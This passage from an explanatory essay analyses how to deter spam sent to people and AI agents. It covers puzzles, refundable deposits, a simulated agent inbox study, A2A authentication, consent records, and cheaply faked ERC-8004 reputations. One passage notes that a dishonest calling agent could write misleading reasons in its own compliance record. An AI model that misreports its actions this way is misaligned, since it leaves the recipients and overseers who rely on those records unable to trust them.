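Another way to handle introductions is to require the sender's computer to solve a puzzle before sending a first message. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring this kind of computation from senders in 1992. In hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, then scrambles them with a standard mathematical function. It changes the number until the result starts with enough zeros. Finding the right number takes many attempts, but the recipient can check it in one. The sender can't reuse the answer for somebody else, because the recipient's address is part of the puzzle.

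In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer who bought computers that each cost about $1 a day to own and run could earn a living from 2,000 emails a day per machine, at the highest price spammers had ever charged, 0.1 cents per email. The puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to hold each machine to that number. If spammers hijacked a million computers instead, bringing spam down to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle that took nearly six minutes, which would limit each machine to 250 emails a day.

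Both limits look generous for the average computer, which sent only about 60 emails a day, leaving out mailing lists. But some honest people send far more, and many switch on their computers just before they write. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The limits would have interfered with 0.6% to 1.6% of them over a day, and with 5% to 13% over an hour. They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email would not work.

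Gardner-Stephen replied in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* that senders should have to solve a puzzle only when a filter flags their mail as suspicious. That would spare most honest senders, but it depends on the filter detecting spam, which is harder when an agent writes each message afresh.

Puzzles also have little effect on agents that write tailored emails. At $1 a day per machine, the six-minute puzzle adds 0.4 cents per email. This multiplies the cost of bulk email, which is $80 per million, by about 50. But an agent that spends one cent per email would then spend 1.4 cents. With a $25 profit per sale, it would need one sale in about 1,800 emails to break even, instead of one in 2,500.

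### A deposit that the recipient can keep

In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed that strangers leave a deposit, called an attention bond, when they send a message. Unlike a solved puzzle, the deposit can compensate the recipient for reading. The recipient announces the amount, and software deletes any stranger's message that arrives without it. After reading a message, the recipient decides whether to return the money or keep it. A sender whom the recipient accepts goes on an allowlist and needs no deposit next time.

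Requiring a deposit shifts the work of sorting messages to senders, who know what the messages contain, from recipients, who haven't read them yet. It can also leave both sides better off than a perfect filter would. Suppose a company would gain 50 cents from a message that is worth nothing to the recipient and takes 8 cents' worth of time to read. A perfect filter would block it, so neither side would gain anything. If the recipient instead reads the message and keeps a 20-cent deposit, the company gains 30 cents and the recipient gains 12.

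Let *d* be the deposit and *q* the chance of getting it back. The sender then expects to lose

*d* × (1 − *q*)

on each message, in addition to the cost of sending it. The table applies a 10-cent deposit to the agent that spends one cent on an email and makes $25 per sale.

| Sender | Chance of a refund | Expected loss | Total cost per email | Emails per sale at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
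| Any sender, with no deposit | Not applicable | 0¢ | 1¢ | 2,500 |
| Sender whom most people welcome | 95% | 0.5¢ | 1.5¢ | 1,667 |
| Sender who divides opinion | 50% | 5¢ | 6¢ | 417 |
| Spammer | 5% | 9.5¢ | 10.5¢ | 238 |

The deposit costs the spammer 19 times as much as the welcome sender, although nobody had to judge either in advance. The spammer now needs one sale in every 238 emails, a slightly higher rate than the one in 268 at which sales would also cover the readers' time.

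Senders also have to pay the deposit before recipients respond. A freelancer who writes to 20 possible clients needs $2 and will probably get nearly all of it back, while someone who writes to 10,000 strangers needs $1,000.

Payment fees can undermine this calculation. Rosenberg and Jennings assumed that a payment company would take 15% of each transfer. If a sender deposits 5 cents, the recipient gets 4.25 cents and can return only 3.6, so the sender loses 1.4 cents even when the message is welcome. (They give the loss as 0.65 cents, which counts only the second fee.) With a 10-cent deposit, the two fees would total 2.8 cents, more than five times what a welcome sender expects to forfeit.

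A service that holds both parties' balances can avoid these fees. On iLands, a 10-cent deposit would be about 100 tokens, and the company could return it by changing two numbers in its own records. That wouldn't help the people its agents have been emailing, such as Jeff Sebo, who don't have iLands balances.

### Poor senders, rich spammers and greedy recipients

The email writer John Levine objected to deposits on email in *Attention Bonds* (2008), published in Internet and e-mail policy and practice. He wrote that a couple of dollars is nothing to an American professional but a large part of a week's spare money for somebody in a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, who may not have a bank account. He also thought a payment system for email would be enormously expensive. PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day at the time, and he estimated that deposits on even one email in a hundred would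 require about a thousand times as many.

A ten-cent deposit is much smaller than a $2 one, and software can now make small payments without a person clicking through screens. But a deposit is still a problem for poor senders, and lowering it for everybody would also help spammers. It would be better to give strangers more than one way to reach people. Someone without money could ask a mutual contact to vouch for them, or use a slower queue for messages without deposits.

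Spammers who can afford to lose their deposits are less of a problem because recipients keep the money. A seller who makes $1,000 per sale could lose nearly every 10-cent deposit and still break even with one sale per 9,500 emails or so. But recipients would receive an average of 9.5 cents per email for about 8.3 cents' worth of their time, and those who still objected could demand a larger deposit.

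It matters that the money goes to recipients. In BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Van Alstyne discussed Yahoo and AOL's plans to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. He thought the charge would reduce fraud but increase advertising, because emails from companies that could afford it would be treated as legitimate.

Greedy recipients are the more serious weakness. A recipient who keeps every deposit has turned it into a fee, and a welcome sender then loses 10 cents per message instead of half a cent. Recipients can also set the price too high. Let *r* be the cost of reading a message, *m* its average value to the recipient, and *g* the most that any sender could gain from it. If message values are evenly spread, Loder and colleagues' model gives two different prices for the sender's expected loss:

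- best for senders and recipients together: *r* − *m*
- most profitable for the recipient: (*g* + *r* − *m*) ÷ 2

Suppose reading a message costs the recipient 8.3 cents, the average message is worth nothing to them, and senders' gains are spread evenly between nothing and $1. A price of 8.3 cents gives senders and the recipient the largest combined benefit, and about 92% of senders would pay it. The recipient earns most by charging 54 cents, which only 46% would pay. Senders who would gain between 8.3 and 54 cents then send nothing, even though their gain exceeds the cost of reading.

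Recipients may also pretend to have interests in order to attract deposits, as Loder and colleagues acknowledge. Levine likewise expected scammers to lure people into writing to them. AI agents would make this easy to do in bulk. One person could run thousands of agents that seem to want research briefs and collect 10 cents from every agent that offers one.

One fix that Loder and colleagues mention is to give forfeited deposits to charity or to other users. Recipients would then gain nothing by lying, but they would also get no compensation for their time. A service could instead publish how often each recipient returns deposits. Senders need an estimate of *q* to decide whether to write, and they would avoid anyone who never returns the money.

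Deposits work less well in a forum than in an inbox. A post that 1,000 people read for ten seconds each uses $83 worth of their time. A deposit that large would deter nearly every newcomer, since even one with a 95% chance of a refund would expect to lose more than $4. If moderators usually delete an unwanted post after 20 people have seen it, the lost time is worth only $1.67, and a deposit of that size would cost the same newcomer about 8 cents on average. The forum would also have to decide who judges the post, and moderators who kept the money would be tempted, like a greedy recipient, to withhold refunds that were due.

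### Deposits among 16,000 simulated agents

Like people, agents have limited attention. A message normally enters an agent's context as soon as it arrives, and once the context is full, the agent drops the oldest text. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, tested how this affects an agent arranging 20 meetings at once. In 97% of cases, the agent proposed times that people had already rejected, because it had dropped their replies. With the whole history available, it did so in about 11%. An unwanted message therefore takes up an agent's attention and may also push out information the agent needs.

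Researchers from the MIT Media Lab proposed that messages wait in an inbox outside the agent's context. The recipient's rules determine which messages the agent reads, what it remembers, how large a deposit moves a message to the front, and how much a reply may reveal. Senders can't see these rules. A message without a deposit stays in the inbox, though the agent may never read it, whereas an attention bond system would delete it.

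In the main test, one agent had to find ten others that shared a private interest. The society contained 24 such agents among 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000. A language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, made each decision using only what that agent knew. The researchers set the amount of spam high enough that an agent reading in order of arrival would never reach a genuine request, so its score of zero was part of the design.

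Agents that read messages with deposits before other messages did much better. The request reached about 60% of the 24 when the searching agent knew whom to contact or could look them up in a directory, and groups of ten formed in roughly half the societies. The figure was about the same for societies of every size, which is less impressive than it sounds because each agent received a similar amount of mail regardless of size.

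In a separate test, deposits were not enough when more messages carried them than the agent could read. The agent received 32 messages, of which nine carried deposits, the one it needed and eight unwanted ones. It always found the right message when it could read 16, enough to cover all nine, but less than half the time when it could read only four, as expected from picking four of the nine at random. Letting the model choose from one-line summaries raised the success rate to 77%, but used nearly five times as many tokens as reading only the right message.

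### When few agents use the inbox, or spammers pay

The benefits depended heavily on how many agents used the new inbox. Sreedhar and colleagues tested this on a map of real email contacts among 1,005 people. Agents without the new inbox read messages in order of arrival and so missed every request. In a direct search, the searching agent wrote to the best matches. In a forwarded search, it wrote to four contacts, each of which could pass the request on to two more, for up to five steps. The table shows how many matching agents each search found, as a share of what it found when every agent used the inbox.

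| Agents using the inbox | Direct search | Forwarded search |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 1% |
| 50% | 42% | 5% |
| 75% | 73% | 28% |

A direct request has to get through only one inbox, while forwarded requests passed through 3.7 on average. If a request has a 50% chance of being read at each inbox, its chance of getting through 3.7 of them is about 8% (0.5^3.7), close to the 5% in the experiment.

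Filters that make mistakes cause similar losses. When agents used a model to sort their mail into folders, direct searches found 21% to 26% of what agents with unlimited attention would have found, and forwarded searches found 4% to 10%. The losses persisted even without spam, because the model often classified genuine requests as junk.

Deposits also stopped working when spammers paid them. An attacker who paid half the required deposit gained nothing, but when one paid the full amount, agents were back to reading requests in order of arrival. When an attacker paid double, agents did not read genuine requests at all.

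The researchers set the amount the attackers paid and did not determine whether a real spammer would find that amount worth paying. The expected-loss formula gives a rough answer. A spammer who attaches a 10-cent deposit to each of 10,000 messages and gets 5% of the deposits back loses $950, which 38 sales at $25 would cover. Most sellers of cheap research would give up, but a seller of $1,000 contracts might well pay twice as much.

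The simulation's refund rule also needs changing before anyone uses it with real money. Senders got their deposit back only if the recipient read and answered the message. A spammer would therefore get a refund after a polite "no, thank you", and an honest sender could lose a deposit because nobody opened the message. An attention bond is fairer to honest senders because the refund depends on the recipient's opinion of the message.

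### What A2A checks about a sender

Refunds and allowlists both depend on knowing who sent a message. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents run by different parties find and message each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its name, description, skills and web address, all supplied by the agent's operator. *EREBOTS 4.0* (2026), by Pacioni, Calvaresi and colleagues, describes an assistant that reads these cards to decide which specialist agents to call.

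According to *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), A2A checks callers with four ordinary web methods. With an API key, the caller presents a secret code that the recipient issued earlier. OAuth gives the caller limited permission, and OpenID Connect lets another service confirm its login. With mutual TLS, both computers present certificates. These methods let a recipient confirm that a caller holds valid credentials and may use a particular skill.

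Suppose a bookshop runs an agent that answers questions about its stock, and an iLands agent with a valid key asks whether the shop would like a $20 newsletter. The bookshop can confirm that the key is genuine and that its holder is allowed to ask questions. But it can't tell from the key who told the agent to sell newsletters, and A2A has no standard record of whether the bookshop agreed to receive offers. If 1,000 iLands agents each have a key, the bookshop may not be able to tell that one company runs them all.

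This gap is typical of agent protocols. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them and found that most handle delivery and message formats well but offer little help with clarifying or verifying what a message means, so developers have to add that themselves. The assistant that Pacioni and colleagues built passed 97 requirements in A2A's official test kit and failed none, but it keeps its users' consent settings in its own database, where another company's agent wouldn't be set up to look.

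### Terms that the caller accepts

Kadaboina's proposal, whose name is Sanskrit for "consent", would add three kinds of record to A2A and MCP without changing either standard:

1. A *PolicyDocument* contains the recipient's terms in a form that software can read, with a version number and a fingerprint that reveals any later change.
2. A *ConsentRecord* states, clause by clause, whether the calling agent understood and accepted those terms.
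3. An *AdherenceEvent* records each action the agent considered, the clause that applied, its decision and its reasons.

If the caller disputes a clause, the recipient must block the skills that the clause governs but can leave the others open. When the terms change, the caller must review them again. Kadaboina built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. Half the customers spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, and he argues that an agent can at least read every clause.

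Anumati records the caller's consent to the recipient's terms, not the recipient's consent to be contacted. It could still help the bookshop. If the shop's terms prohibited unsolicited offers, the iLands agent would have to accept that clause before asking its first question. If the agent then tried to sell a newsletter, the shop could show that the agent had broken a rule it had explicitly accepted, which would make it easier to justify blocking the operator or keeping a deposit.

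The weakness is that the calling agent writes its own record. A dishonest agent can note that its offer is "a helpful suggestion" and therefore allowed, and an honest one can write the same thing by mistake. Kadaboina used a standard mathematical method to check that the records follow the proposal's rules, such as the rule that no agent uses a skill without a ConsentRecord, but this check can't show that the reasons in the records are true.

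The recipient would need to issue a record of consent to be contacted. It could name the operator, the kind of message and an end date, and the recipient could withdraw it at any time. One refusal would then cover every agent the operator runs. A group chat would need a record from each member, because one member can't accept advertisements on behalf of the others.

### Messages with a category and a signature

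*Jagarin* (Kadaboina, 2026) summarises another of Kadaboina's proposals, the Agent-Centric Exchange (ACE), a message format for companies and other institutions to write to people's personal agents. Each message belongs to one of five categories: deadlines, commercial offers, rewards, social updates and security alerts. It also has a field for affiliate relationships and the basis of any recommendation, similar to the proposed label for paid tool results. The sender signs the message, and the recipient's software checks the signature against a key on the sender's website.

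If senders used the categories honestly, a personal agent could archive every irrelevant offer without reading it closely. In the full design, the agent compares each offer with the user's past purchases, so someone who often buys running shoes might hear about a sale on them but not about a new credit card.

The signature protects people from impostors, since a scammer can't sign as their bank. Like the authentication that Gmail requires, it doesn't show that the recipient wants the message, and a spammer whose domain gets blocked can buy another.

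Senders also choose the category, and some categories get more attention. Security alerts skip the relevance score and can interrupt the user. A shop could label a sale that ends on Friday as a deadline, or send an antivirus ad as a security alert. Kadaboina's program for sorting ordinary email already has a milder form of this problem. It treats any email with a deadline the recipient must meet as an obligation, even if the email also advertises something, so an insurer could add an offer to every renewal notice. A deposit that the recipient keeps if the sender picks the wrong category would discourage mislabeling.

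Kadaboina's ACE prototype doesn't verify the signatures yet, and it gives every commercial offer the highest relevance score. He acknowledges that institutions don't yet have a reason to adopt the format. A company that wants customers to see its offers gains little from adding labels that let software file them away, unless agents start to ignore unlabelled messages.

### A reputation for a quarter of a cent

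Levine argued that if email had reliable identities, reputation systems would be a more direct remedy than deposits. ERC-8004, a standard introduced in January 2026, offers a test of this. It lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls, and lets others rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all ERC-8004 registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

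| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers who showed signs of coordination | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

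On Base, a reputation costs about a quarter of what an agent spends on one email. The profit from one $25 sale would pay for more than 9,000 reputations.

In this system, nobody can forge a rating from another person's account, but anyone can open as many accounts as they like. Reviewers don't need to put down a deposit, register, or have used the agent. The only restriction is that owners can't rate their own agents, and they can get around it by opening a second account.

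One rating is often enough, because the standard puts almost no limit on how large a score can be. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* with a single rating of

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

According to the standard's documentation, users should choose which reviewers to count rather than average every rating. This is sensible, but Xiong and colleagues point out that the systems for judging reviewers don't exist yet. Reviewers also use the same field for different things. On Base, 730 of the 764 scores above 100 were labelled as revenue. The signs of coordination suggest that far fewer independent parties wrote the ratings than the number of accounts implies. They don't prove dishonesty,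 since a company that tests many agents automatically might leave similar signs.

The simplest way to raise the price of an attack is to limit scores to a range such as 0 to 100, which stops the cheapest one. An attacker would then need about 1,550 ratings of zero to halve the top agent's average, but at $0.0027 each, these would cost only about $4.

Requiring proof of purchase, which ERC-8004 already supports as an option, would do more. If each rating had to follow a $20 purchase from the agent, those 1,550 ratings would cost $31,000, all paid to the victim. The rule is much weaker against false praise, because an owner who buys from their own agent gets the money back. If a marketplace took 15% of every sale, each fake purchase would cost the owner $3, or $300 for a hundred reviews. That might still be worthwhile for an agent that sells expensive services, but not for one that sells a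 few $25 briefs.

Reviewers could also leave deposits, which they would lose for false ratings. Somebody would have to decide which ratings were false, and a dishonest judge could keep the money, much as a greedy recipient can. Deposits would discourage honest customers from writing reviews, since they gain little from doing so.

Rosenberg and Jennings described another approach, in which a person's own contacts determine whose opinions count. A friend's rating would carry more weight than a rating from a friend's friend, and a thousand strangers who praise each other would have no influence unless one of them had a link to that person's network. The difficulty of building a reputation would then depend on how hard it is to win the trust of real people, however cheap new accounts become. The system could not distinguish an honest newcomer with no contacts from a fake one, so newcomers would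 still need a deposit or some other way to get their first message read.
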